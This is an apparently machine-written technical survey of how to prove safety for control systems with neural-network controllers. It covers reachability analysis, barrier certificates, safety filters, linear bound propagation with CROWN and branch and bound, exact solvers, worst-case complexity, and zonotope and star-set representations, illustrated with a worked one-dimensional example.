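# Reachability analysis and barrier certificates for systems with neural controllers

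## Closed loops with neural controllers, and what it means to prove them safe

Reachability analysis and barrier certificates are mathematical methods for proving that a system which changes over time will never enter a dangerous state. Control engineers developed them for conventional controllers, and over roughly the past decade researchers have extended them to systems controlled by neural networks, such as aircraft, robots and drug pumps. Each action the network takes changes the world, which supplies its next input. This cycle repeats for as long as the machine runs, so a proof of safety has to cover all of it rather than a single output.

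### State, plant and controller

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and the length of that list is its *dimension*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses five numbers for a car on a race track: two position coordinates, the heading, the speed and the turn rate. The *plant* is the physical system being controlled, described by its equations of motion. The *controller* reads the state and picks an action. For the race car, an action is a pair of accelerations, one along the track and one for turning.

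Plant and controller together form the *closed loop*. Write x for the current state, u for the action and x⁺ for the state one time step later. The plant is then a function x⁺ = f(x, u), the controller is a function u = π(x), and the closed loop is

x⁺ = f(x, π(x)).

Once somebody has fixed the network π, no free choice remains in this equation. Each state determines the next.

Real plants move continuously, so their equations usually give a rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u). A digital controller acts in steps. It reads the state at regular intervals, and the actuator holds the controller's last output constant until the next reading. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) documents the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, in which the interval ranges from 0.02 seconds for balancing a pole on a cart to one second for docking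 a spacecraft.

The choice between the two descriptions affects what a proof establishes, because a discrete-time proof covers only the sampled instants. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to turn away from another aircraft, and checked for near-collisions once a second. An aircraft at the top permitted speed of 1,200 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Any near-collision found this way is real, but a proof of safety would need an extra margin to account for the gaps between samples.

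### A running example

A plant with a single state number is enough to try out the main methods by hand:

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u.

Without control (u = 0) the state grows by a tenth at every step, so it drifts away from zero on whichever side it started. The controller is a network of two neurons. Each neuron computes a ReLU, the function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise:

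u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x).

For positive x only the first term is active, and u = −2x. For negative x only the second is, and it gives 2·(−x), which is again −2x. The network therefore equals −2x everywhere, and the closed loop is

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.2x = 0.9x.

The loop shrinks x by a tenth per step, and the unsafe states are those with |x| greater than 1. A straight line doesn't need two neurons, but we already know how this loop behaves, so it is easy to see how much of that behavior a given method recovers.

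### What there is to prove

A safety claim must specify the *initial set* of states in which the system may start, the *unsafe set* of states it must never enter, and the *goal set* of states it should reach. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a car follows another on a motorway. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the follower between 10 and 11, each at a speed within a narrow range, and the lead car suddenly brakes. A state is unsafe if the gap between the cars is smaller than 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The task is to show that no start in those ranges leads to an unsafe state within five seconds.

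Wind, friction and imperfect motors add a *disturbance* w, and the loop becomes x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) + w. The methods here mostly assume only that w stays within a known bound. One state then has many possible successors, and the claim has to hold for every sequence of disturbances within the bound. This bound can be tiny. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark for a simple wheeled vehicle, it is ±0.0001 units of acceleration, so a proof for that benchmark doesn't cover larger disturbances, such as those from driving on gravel.

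Most specifications take one of four forms, including *avoid*, *reach* and *reach-avoid*. An avoid specification holds if no trajectory enters the unsafe set up to some final time. A reach specification holds if every trajectory enters the goal set by then. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) lets the arrival time depend on the starting state, but requires all disturbed trajectories from that state to be in the goal set at that time. A reach-avoid specification combines the two. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, for example, a robot must reach a target square within six seconds and avoid an obstacle on the way.

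A system has *stability* around a target state if trajectories that start close to the target stay close and eventually converge to it, with no time limit. The starting states from which the system converges make up the *region of attraction*. Neither stability nor safety implies the other. A stable system can pass through the unsafe set on its way to the target, and a vehicle that circles forever outside the unsafe set is safe but never converges. Tools that compute only over a fixed time sometimes check a bounded-time condition instead. For the pole on the cart, the ARCH-COMP specification requires the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth.

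In the running example, the avoid question is whether |x| can ever exceed 1, and the stability question is whether x tends to 0.

### Why simulation cannot settle the matter

The obvious way to check a closed loop is to simulate it many times and look for failures. One bad run shows that the system is unsafe and how it fails. But simulators round their numbers, so an apparent failure needs to be checked. Sasaki and colleagues explain that CORA, a reachability tool from Munich, repeats each violating run with rigorous set arithmetic before it reports a failure.

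A successful run shows only that the trajectory it followed is safe. The initial set usually contains infinitely many states, and each state can produce a different trajectory under each sequence of disturbances, so any finite number of runs leaves nearly all trajectories untested.

Bak and Tran compared backward reachability analysis with random simulation on a proposed neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In this version, 45 small networks replace a very large lookup table and issue one of five turn advisories every second. Working backwards from near-collision states, they found starting positions from which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advisories, and an intruder that flies straight. The search usually took less than a minute of computing. They then simulated a hundred batches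 of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 failures on average. When the aircraft were also closing in altitude, the average was 0.07, or some seven failures in 150 million runs, so more than nine in ten batches must have contained none. In those few failures, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

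A batch of runs without failures is statistical evidence that failures are rare among encounters drawn in the same way, but it doesn't prove that there are none. Sampling can provide a proof only when combined with a proven bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can drift apart, because each run then covers a small region around itself. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that work this way. It reserves the term *falsification* for the organised search for a failure, which needs fewer assumptions than a proof and gives a weaker guarantee.

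A verification method is *sound* if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict given enough computing time. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they can return verified, falsified or unknown. An unknown result may mean that the controller is unsafe, or only that the computed bounds are too loose. On the spacecraft benchmark, CORA's simulated approaches looked stable for the full 40 seconds, but its computed set of possible states grew disproportionately large, and the result was unknown.

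Splitting a hard problem into smaller cases can restore completeness. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how the leading verifiers for single networks do this through branch and bound. Bak and Tran prove a completeness theorem for a method that rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. As the grid is refined, the method eventually finds either a proof of safety or a real failure of the original system, but the proof of safety covers only the system with rounded inputs.

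### Why checking the network alone is not enough

A large part of neural network verification concerns a single pass through the network: for every input in this region, the output lies in that region. The usual name is *open-loop verification*. (In control engineering "open-loop" has a second meaning, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) illustrates: control that issues its actions without looking at the state.)

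A well-known open-loop property of the collision avoidance networks is that they command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network with this property can still cause a collision, because the property doesn't specify how sharp the turn must be or what the network commands a second later. Bak and Tran found a case in which the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving clear. It was clear early on that the proof had to include the equations of motion, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) starts from that need in its closed-loop analysis of two similar systems.

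The running example illustrates the gap. Suppose we have proved only that the network's output lies between −2 and 2 whenever |x| is at most 1. The controller u = −2x satisfies this bound, but so does u = +2x, which pushes the state outward. The bound also applies only while |x| is at most 1, and it does not guarantee that |x| will stay in that range.

Feedback also magnifies small errors. A slightly wrong action puts the next state slightly off course, where the network receives an input less like its training data, makes a larger error, and moves the state further still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, for some problems, a controller that learns by copying an expert can have an error in operation that exceeds its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.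 This can happen even when the plant damps small disturbances by itself and the expert steers it well. In a simulation of one such plant, every learned controller tested produced larger errors than applying no control. The theorem is a worst-case result for smooth, deterministic controllers that learn from demonstrations alone, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. Still, it shows that accuracy on test data does not guarantee accuracy in the closed loop.

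### Proofs for a fixed time and proofs without a time limit

The first way to include the plant in the proof is to track the *reachable set*, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. The method starts from the initial set, computes every state the loop can reach from it in one step, and repeats this until the final time. The exact sets are seldom computable, so the method computes an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that contains the true one. If the over-approximation never overlaps the unsafe set, the system avoids the unsafe set at every step. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may contain only states the system cannot reach.

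The computation can also run backwards from the unsafe set or the goal. To prove that the system avoids the unsafe set, one computes all states from which *some* disturbance leads into it and shows that the initial set contains none of them. To prove that the system reaches the goal, one computes the states from which *every* disturbance leads there.

A reachability proof, whether it runs forward or backward in time, ordinarily establishes safety only up to its final time. For example, proving that a car stays safe for five seconds behind a braking car does not prove that it is safe in the sixth. Extending the proof to later times is hard because the over-approximation of the reachable set tends to grow with each step.

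The second way proves safety for all time. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, so the system is safe if such a set contains every initial state and no unsafe one. In discrete time, checking invariance takes only one step, because if f(x, π(x)) lies in the set for every x in the set, the state also stays there at every later step. A *certificate* is a function of the state whose checkable properties imply safety for all time or, for stability, convergence. Wang and colleagues describe a certificate as replacing a condition on whole trajectories with a condition at each point.

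Proving safety this way requires finding an invariant set, and the harmless states rarely form one. A race car can be well inside the track but already moving too fast to avoid the wall. The invariant set has to exclude such states, and more of them as the speed rises. Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal formula for constructing control barrier functions, which are one kind of certificate. Certificates also provide less information than reachable sets about deadlines and sequences of events. Manganaris and colleagues find that they are mostly limited to showing that a system stays inside a set and converges.

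When a certificate exists, the safety argument can be very short. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural controller that doses the antibiotic vancomycin every twelve hours and must never push the blood concentration above a toxic limit. The network is required only to ensure that, if the concentration is c when a dose is due, the new dose alone adds no more than the limit minus c at its peak. A network verifier can check this condition in a single pass. A separate machine-checked proof shows that the condition keeps the concentration below the limit for any number of doses, provided that each dose has time to peak before the next. A property of the network alone is enough here because the paper derives it from the plant, a deliberately simple model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume.

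Reachability proofs and certificate proofs both require bounding an expression that contains the network over a whole region of states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use one verifier both to enclose the next reachable set and to check the conditions on a certificate.

### Safety filters

The same mathematics has a third use, which is to keep the system safe while it is running. A *safety filter* sits between the controller and the plant, checks each action the controller proposes, and replaces any that would endanger safety. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor that decides whether the proposed action is acceptable, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback outright, while others apply the acceptable action closest to the proposed one.

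The filter needs a set in which every state has *some* allowed action that keeps the system inside, which is a slightly weaker property than invariance. If the system starts in such a set and the filter rejects every action that would take it out, the system stays there whatever the controller proposes. Nobody then has to verify the network, which may be far too large to verify. The safety proof depends instead on the filter and its model of the plant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on such filters, gives a practical reason for using them: verification techniques have historically trailed new kinds of controller by years or decades. The guarantee covers only safety, so a poor controller that the filter keeps overruling may never finish its task.

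## Bounding a neural controller's output over a set of states

Reachability and certificate proofs both require bounds on the network's output over a region of states. The region is usually a *box*, in which each state variable ranges over its own interval, and the bounds must enclose every output the network can produce for states in the box. A single proof may compute such bounds many thousands of times, so they must be quick to compute, but they must also be tight enough to decide whether the property holds.

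### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method replaces every number in the calculation with a range. To add two ranges, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To multiply a range by a number, one multiplies both ends, then swaps them if the number is negative. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the range of its output. Carrying ranges through the layers this way is called *interval bound propagation*, and it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

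In the running example, take the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Each of the two neurons outputs something between 0 and 1. The term −2·ReLU(x) therefore lies in [−2, 0] and the term 2·ReLU(−x) in [0, 2], so the action u lies in [−2, 2]. The plant equation x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u then gives

x⁺ ∈ [−1.1, 1.1] + [−0.2, 0.2] = [−1.3, 1.3].

The true range is [−0.9, 0.9], because substituting u = −2x gives x⁺ = 0.9x. The bound on u is exact, since −2x takes every value from −2 to 2 on this box. The error comes from the final addition, where interval arithmetic treats 1.1x and 0.1u as if they varied independently. It adds their maxima, even though 1.1x is largest at x = 1 and 0.1u is largest at x = −1. (For the same reason, it puts x − x in [−2, 2].) A tighter enclosure therefore has to account for how the action depends on the state.

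### Linear bounds on a ReLU

*Linear bound propagation* encloses the controller's output over a set of states between two linear functions of the input. Weighted sums are already linear, so in a ReLU network only the ReLUs need approximating.

Suppose a neuron's input y lies between l and h. If h is at most 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if l is at least 0, it always outputs y. Both cases are exact. The difficulty is the *unstable* neuron, whose interval crosses zero, because the graph of the ReLU bends there. The straight line that joins the two ends of the graph lies above it, and any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below it:

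αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l).

A slope of 0 makes the lower line exact for negative y and a slope of 1 makes it exact for positive y, but no slope does both. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets each neuron have its own lower line. Choosing these lines gave tighter guarantees than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that is a special case of CROWN. CROWN also covers smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. It was originally developed outside control theory, to compute how far one can perturb a network's input with a guarantee that the network's answer stays the same.

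### Backward substitution

To combine the lines, the method starts from the quantity of interest and works back towards the input. Write z₁ for ReLU(x) and z₂ for ReLU(−x). The next state in the running example is then

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.2z₁ + 0.2z₂.

For an upper bound, we may replace each neuron only with something that cannot make the total smaller. The coefficient of z₂ is positive, so its upper line takes its place, and the coefficient of z₁ is negative, so its lower line does. On [−1, 1] the upper line for z₂ is −0.5x + 0.5, and with slope 0.5 the lower line for z₁ is 0.5x. This gives

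x⁺ ≤ 1.1x − 0.2(0.5x) + 0.2(−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.9x + 0.1.

The opposite choices give x⁺ ≥ 0.9x − 0.1. Over [−1, 1], the upper bound is largest at x = 1 and the lower bound is smallest at x = −1, so the next state also lies in [−1, 1]. The set is therefore invariant, meaning that a trajectory starting in it never leaves. The interval result could not prove this.

A deeper network repeats the step once per layer. Li and colleagues write such a network as F(x) = c·zⁿ, where the outputs of layer k are zᵏ = ReLU(Wᵏzᵏ⁻¹) and z⁰ is the input x. The sign of each entry of c decides which line replaces the matching neuron in the last layer. The result is linear in Wⁿzⁿ⁻¹, and hence in the outputs of the layer before, where the choice of lines starts again. At the end there remains a linear function of the input that lies below the network everywhere on the box:

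F(x) ≥ a·x + b.

Finding its minimum requires no search. Each coordinate with a positive coefficient takes the lower end of its interval, and each coordinate with a negative one takes the upper end:

minimum = Σᵢ [max(aᵢ, 0)·lᵢ + min(aᵢ, 0)·hᵢ] + b.

If this number is positive, F is positive on the whole box.

The lines for a hidden neuron depend on its own bounds l and h, which must be computed first. Interval arithmetic can supply them, but treating each hidden neuron as an output and running the same procedure on the part of the network before it gives tighter bounds. The recursion ends at the input, whose range is the box. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, since both work backward through the network layer by layer.

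The slopes can be set anywhere between 0 and 1, and every choice gives a valid bound. If both neurons in the running example use slope α, the upper bound on the next state is 1.1 − 0.2α. Slope 0 gives 1.1, which does not prove invariance, and slope 1 gives the exact value, 0.9. The α-CROWN variant searches for good slopes by gradient methods, and the bound is sound whenever the search stops. Akinwande and colleagues describe the tuned bounds as competitive with those from linear programming, a slower method that optimises over all the neurons' constraints together.

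Tuning doesn't remove all the slack, even here. With slope 1, the enclosure is 0.8x ± 0.1. This gives the exact range over the whole box, but at each x the two bounds are 0.2 apart. At x = 0, for example, they allow any next state between −0.1 and 0.1, although the true next state is 0. The enclosure is tight enough to prove that the system stays in the box, but not that it converges to zero.

### One graph for the network, the plant and the certificate

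With slope 0.5, the linear enclosure of the action is −2x ± 1, which ranges from −3 to 3 over the box and is wider than the exact [−2, 2] from interval arithmetic. The benefit of the linear enclosure appears only in the plant equation, where the −2x cancels part of the growth in 1.1x. A tool that bounds the network first and then passes only the range to the plant model loses this benefit.

It therefore helps to treat the network and the plant as a single function. Li and colleagues do so in their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN by using a *computation graph*, in which each node is an elementary operation, such as an addition or a ReLU, and each arrow carries a result to the next operation. Backward substitution works on any such graph as long as every operation has linear bounds.

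Equations of motion are full of sines, cosines and products. Where the sine curve bends downward, a tangent lies above it and a chord lies below. Where it bends upward, the two swap roles, and over an interval that contains both kinds of bend, tangents serve on both sides. For a product xy, one can start from the fact that x is at least its lower end lₓ and y at least its lower end l_y. Hence (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

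xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y.

Three similar inequalities give a second lower bound and two upper bounds. Together, the four inequalities form the *McCormick envelope* of the product. The tool also has linear bounds for other operations, including division, exponentials, tanh and softmax, so the plant model can itself be a neural network.

Certificates fit into the same graph. To show that a function V decreases at each step, for example, one asks whether

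F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x)))

is positive. This expression contains the controller once and V twice, and V is often a network too, but the verifier still sees only a graph with one number at the end. Continuous-time conditions involve the gradient of V. For those, the tool adds nodes that compute the gradient by the chain rule, and bounds them like any others.

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, but the regions that matter in control usually have curved boundaries. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition "if x is in region A, then B holds" as the equivalent "either x is outside A or B holds", which can be checked at every point of a box surrounding A. The verifier can certify a box as soon as its bounds establish either half of the statement.

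Composing a separate relaxation for every elementary operation loosens the overall bound, because the slack from each one accumulates. CLIPPER, a many-step reachability algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, instead encloses each multivariate piece of the dynamics as a whole.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are loose because neurons are unstable, and a smaller box has fewer unstable neurons. In the running example, we can split the interval at zero. On [0, 1] the first neuron always passes its input through and the second always outputs 0, so u = −2x with no approximation, and the next state lies in [0, 0.9]. On [−1, 0] the neurons swap roles, and the next state lies in [−0.9, 0]. Together the two halves give exactly [−0.9, 0.9]. The enclosure is also exact at every x, which tuning the slope could not achieve. Splitting tightens interval arithmetic too, but interval arithmetic needs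 four equal pieces to get the next state inside [−1, 1], and no finite number of pieces makes it exact.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier keeps a list of boxes to check. It bounds the controller's output over each box, discards the box if the bound proves the property, and otherwise cuts it in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere. The choice of which side to cut greatly affects the running time. The naive rule halves the longest side, but it usually works better to halve the side with the largest |aᵢ|(hᵢ − lᵢ), the amount by which the linear bound varies along that side.

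In a typical control problem, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting states at once, since a single violation disproves the property. It then computes bounds in one pass without splitting. If that is not enough, it splits the set into smaller boxes while still searching for counterexamples inside them. If time runs out, it reports the result as unknown. Each pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously.

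Parallel hardware makes it practical to process many boxes, but their number can grow very quickly. Halving every side of a box in n dimensions produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes. For a plant with six state variables, three rounds of halving produce 262,144 boxes, which is manageable. With twelve state variables, three rounds produce about 69 billion. A good splitting rule can avoid most of these splits by dividing only the regions and dimensions that need it, but this is not guaranteed.

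Alternatively, the verifier can split on neurons. It picks an unstable neuron and considers positive and negative inputs to that neuron separately. The number of state dimensions then matters less, but k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. Input splits suit small controllers with a few state variables, while networks with thousands of inputs, such as image classifiers, practically require neuron splits.

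Neuron splits have a complication of their own. Consider the case in which the first neuron of the running example is active, so that z₁ = x. With slope 0.5 for the second neuron, the lower bound on the next state becomes

x⁺ ≥ 1.1x − 0.2x + 0.2(−0.5x) = 0.8x.

The lower bound 0.8x has a minimum of −0.8 over the box, at x = −1. But the first neuron is active only when x ≥ 0, so this case excludes that state. Plain bound propagation cannot use this restriction. The variant β-CROWN uses it by subtracting a term βx, with β ≥ 0, from the bound. This does not raise the bound where x ≥ 0, so x⁺ ≥ 0.8x − βx still holds for every state in the case. Setting β = 0.8 gives x⁺ ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. In general, β-CROWN has one such multiplier for each split neuron and tunes the multipliers together with the slopes.

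Later additions refine the same scheme. GenBaB splits on operations other than ReLU, GCP-CROWN adds linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and Clip-and-Verify trims parts of the box using linear constraints that other versions discard. The bounds are also differentiable in the network's weights, so developers can train a controller to be easy to verify, which is important for neural Lyapunov functions.

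### Solvers that encode the network exactly

Another family of methods gives the exact problem to a general-purpose solver. The solver checks whether any input satisfies constraints that encode the network, the box and the negation of the desired property. Any such input is a counterexample, so the property holds over the whole box if the solver shows that none exists.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver of this kind, *Reluplex*, for ReLU networks. It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a combination of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule and corrects the violations as it proceeds. It splits a neuron into its two cases only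 when necessary, and often no split is needed. In tests on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, Reluplex handled networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could analyse.

Mixed-integer programming offers a second exact encoding. Each unstable neuron receives an extra unknown δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities relate its input y to its output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ hδ, z ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

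Setting δ = 1 forces z = y, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0. If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, the inequalities describe the triangle between the ReLU and the straight line above it, which is the same upper line that CROWN uses. A mixed-integer solver branches on the δ's, which makes the same neuron splits. The main difference is that at each branch the solver handles a linear program that involves all the neurons jointly, while CROWN makes one pass that is faster but gives looser bounds.

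Bound propagation tends to work better on large problems than SMT or mixed-integer solvers, which Li and colleagues report scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Mixed-integer encodings also require piecewise-linear networks, and sum-of-squares programming requires polynomials. SMT solvers such as dReal accept sines and exponentials but are slower. Li and colleagues are partly assessing competing methods, since Huan Zhang co-wrote both their tutorial and the original CROWN paper. However, Akinwande and colleagues agree that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks, and two of them, Barrett and Kochenderfer, co-wrote *Reluplex*, which presents an SMT solver.

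### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Every method so far can face an exponential number of cases. This is to be expected, because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input to a ReLU network violates a property is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but an algorithm that always quickly found one, or showed that none exists, would give a quick way to solve every problem in the class NP. That would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

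The proof is possible because ReLU networks can evaluate logical formulas. Let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 if at least one of p, q and r is 1, and 0 otherwise, and 1 − p expresses "not p". With one such neuron per condition, a network can add up how many conditions an input satisfies. Extra neurons enforce inputs close to 0 or 1. Asking whether the total can reach its maximum is then the problem *3-SAT*: can any assignment of true and false satisfy a given list of conditions, each involving at most three variables?

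NP-completeness does not say how slow the best algorithm must be. For that, theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, which held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

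2^O(n log log n / √log n),

in which the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of regions, so it can be verified by checking each region in turn. If the network has d inputs and ℓ layers, with at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d). For one hidden layer of 50 neurons, this bound is on the order of 2,500 regions with two inputs and 16 billion with six. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal, but the conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which no longer supports it.

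NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis and still holds. Froese and colleagues also prove that verification is W[1]-hard in d, even for networks with one hidden layer. This result still holds too, and it is especially relevant to controllers because they have few inputs. Under the standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1], it rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of d multiplied by a power of the network's size that is the same for every d. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that assumption, but refuting the hypothesis does not refute the assumption.

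Other hypotheses can restore many of the lost lower bounds. Brunner and colleagues return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is consistent with the new algorithms and rules out running times such as 2^(s^0.99) for 3-SAT formulas of size s. Translating a formula into a network takes a number of neurons proportional to s, so under this hypothesis no algorithm can verify every network of N neurons in 2^(N^0.99) steps. The brute-force bound may be recoverable too. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses a proposed hypothesis about finding cliques, groups of mutually connected points, in a grid-shaped graph. This hypothesis rules out any substantial improvement in the exponent for the general clique problem. Froese and colleagues derive their bound from a clique problem, with an input dimension proportional to the clique size, so the new hypothesis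 should restore that bound for networks of fixed depth.

The new subexponential 3-SAT algorithms do not speed up practical verifiers. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

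## Computing the reachable states over time

A bound on the controller's output over one box of states covers only one control step. Reachability analysis chains such bounds together up to the final time in the specification.

### The forward algorithm

The algorithm starts from a set X₀ that contains every permitted starting state. It then maintains a set Xₖ that contains every state the loop can be in at the k-th sample. Each control step has four parts:

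1. Enclose the controller's output over Xₖ, for instance between two linear functions of the state.
2. Enclose the plant's motion until the next sample, with the action held constant. This gives the next set, Xₖ₊₁, and a larger set that also covers every instant in between.
3. Compare the larger set with the unsafe set. If they overlap, either split X₀ into smaller pieces and start again, or stop and report "unknown".
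4. Repeat from part 1 with Xₖ₊₁ until the final time.

For a reach specification, the test in part 3 is whether the whole set lies inside the goal.

The procedure is sound by induction. X₀ contains every starting state, and if Xₖ contains every state possible at sample k, then Xₖ₊₁ contains every state possible at the next sample. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write one step as

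Xₖ₊₁ = q(Xₖ) ⊕ E.

Here q is a simple function that approximates the true dynamics, E contains every possible approximation error on Xₖ, and ⊕ adds each element of one set to each element of the other.

For a discrete-time plant, part 2 only requires evaluating a formula. A continuous plant takes more work, because its equations give a rate of change and the enclosure needs the solution. Take ẋ = −x over 0.1 seconds, starting from some x₀ between 0.9 and 1. The tool first guesses a range that the motion will not leave, say 0.8 to 1. Inside that range the state falls at a rate of at most 1, so in 0.1 seconds it drops by at most 0.1 and cannot leave. With the guess confirmed, the tool expands the solution in powers of time:

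x(0.1) = x₀ − 0.1x₀ + 0.005·x(s),

where s is some unknown moment during the step. Since x(s) lies between 0.8 and 1, the last term lies between 0.004 and 0.005. The final state is therefore 0.9x₀ plus a remainder in that interval, which puts it between 0.814 and 0.905. The exact solution gives the same range to three decimals. An enclosure of this form, a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder interval, is a *Taylor model*.

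Some controllers choose from a list instead of computing a number. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark VerticalCAS, networks score nine climb and descent advisories every second, and the pilot receives the one with the highest score. If the bounds on the scores leave two advisories possible, the analysis has to follow both. The pilot then chooses an acceleration in response. The specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools analyzed one fixed rule for choosing it at a time. Sasaki and colleagues report that two of the four initial climb rates are safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but only one is safe if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

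### Why the sets grow

In the running example, the initial set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic multiplies the radius of the set by 1.3 at every step, so the radius is 13.8 after ten steps. Linear bounds with slope 0.5, recomputed at each step, give a radius of 1 at every step. The true radius after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Interval arithmetic does so badly here because it loses the correlation between state and action at every step. Each step starts from the set enlarged by the previous one, so the error compounds. It can also lose the correlation between two state variables. For example, a box of positions and speeds includes the closest position combined with the highest speed, even if no trajectory reaches both at once.

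Boxes also cause *wrapping*, an error that remains even when the bounds on each variable are exact. Suppose a plant's two-variable state rotates by 45 degrees about the origin at every step, and the starting set is the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. After one step the square's corners lie on the axes, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it runs from −√2 to √2 in each variable, with twice the square's area. The next step rotates that box, including the corners that no trajectory reaches. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the box runs from −16 to 16 in each variable and has 256 times the area.

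Tuning the slopes removes all the error in the one-dimensional example, where a slope of 1 gives the true radius at every step. It doesn't help against wrapping, and the remedy for that is to store the set in a shape that can rotate.

### Shapes that keep more information

A *zonotope* is a centre c plus a sum of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

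{c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1}.

Applying a linear map to a zonotope's centre and each of its generators gives the exact image of the set. In the rotation example, the square has two generators, and eight rotations return both to where they started without enlarging the set at any step.

An unstable ReLU is not linear, so it adds a generator. On [−1, 1] the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5 enclose ReLU(x), which therefore equals 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β for some new factor β. If the starting state of the running example is x = β₁, treating both neurons this way gives

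x⁺ = 0.9β₁ − 0.05β₂ + 0.05β₃.

The state and the action share the factor β₁, so the zonotope preserves their correlation. The radius is 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1, the same as with linear bounds. Every further step adds two factors, so there are 21 after ten steps. Tools limit this growth by replacing the smallest generators with a box around them, which brings back a little wrapping.

A *star set* uses the same sum, but any list of linear inequalities can limit the factors. A set can therefore be cut in two at an unstable neuron and each half passed through exactly. In the running example, the cut at zero produces two stars. A positive state stays positive, so no further cuts follow, and ten steps give the exact radius of 0.35. With many unstable neurons, the number of stars can double repeatedly. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes NNV, a tool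 from Vanderbilt University that computes with star sets either exactly or approximately. The exact mode can also return the complete set of inputs that violate a property. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA.

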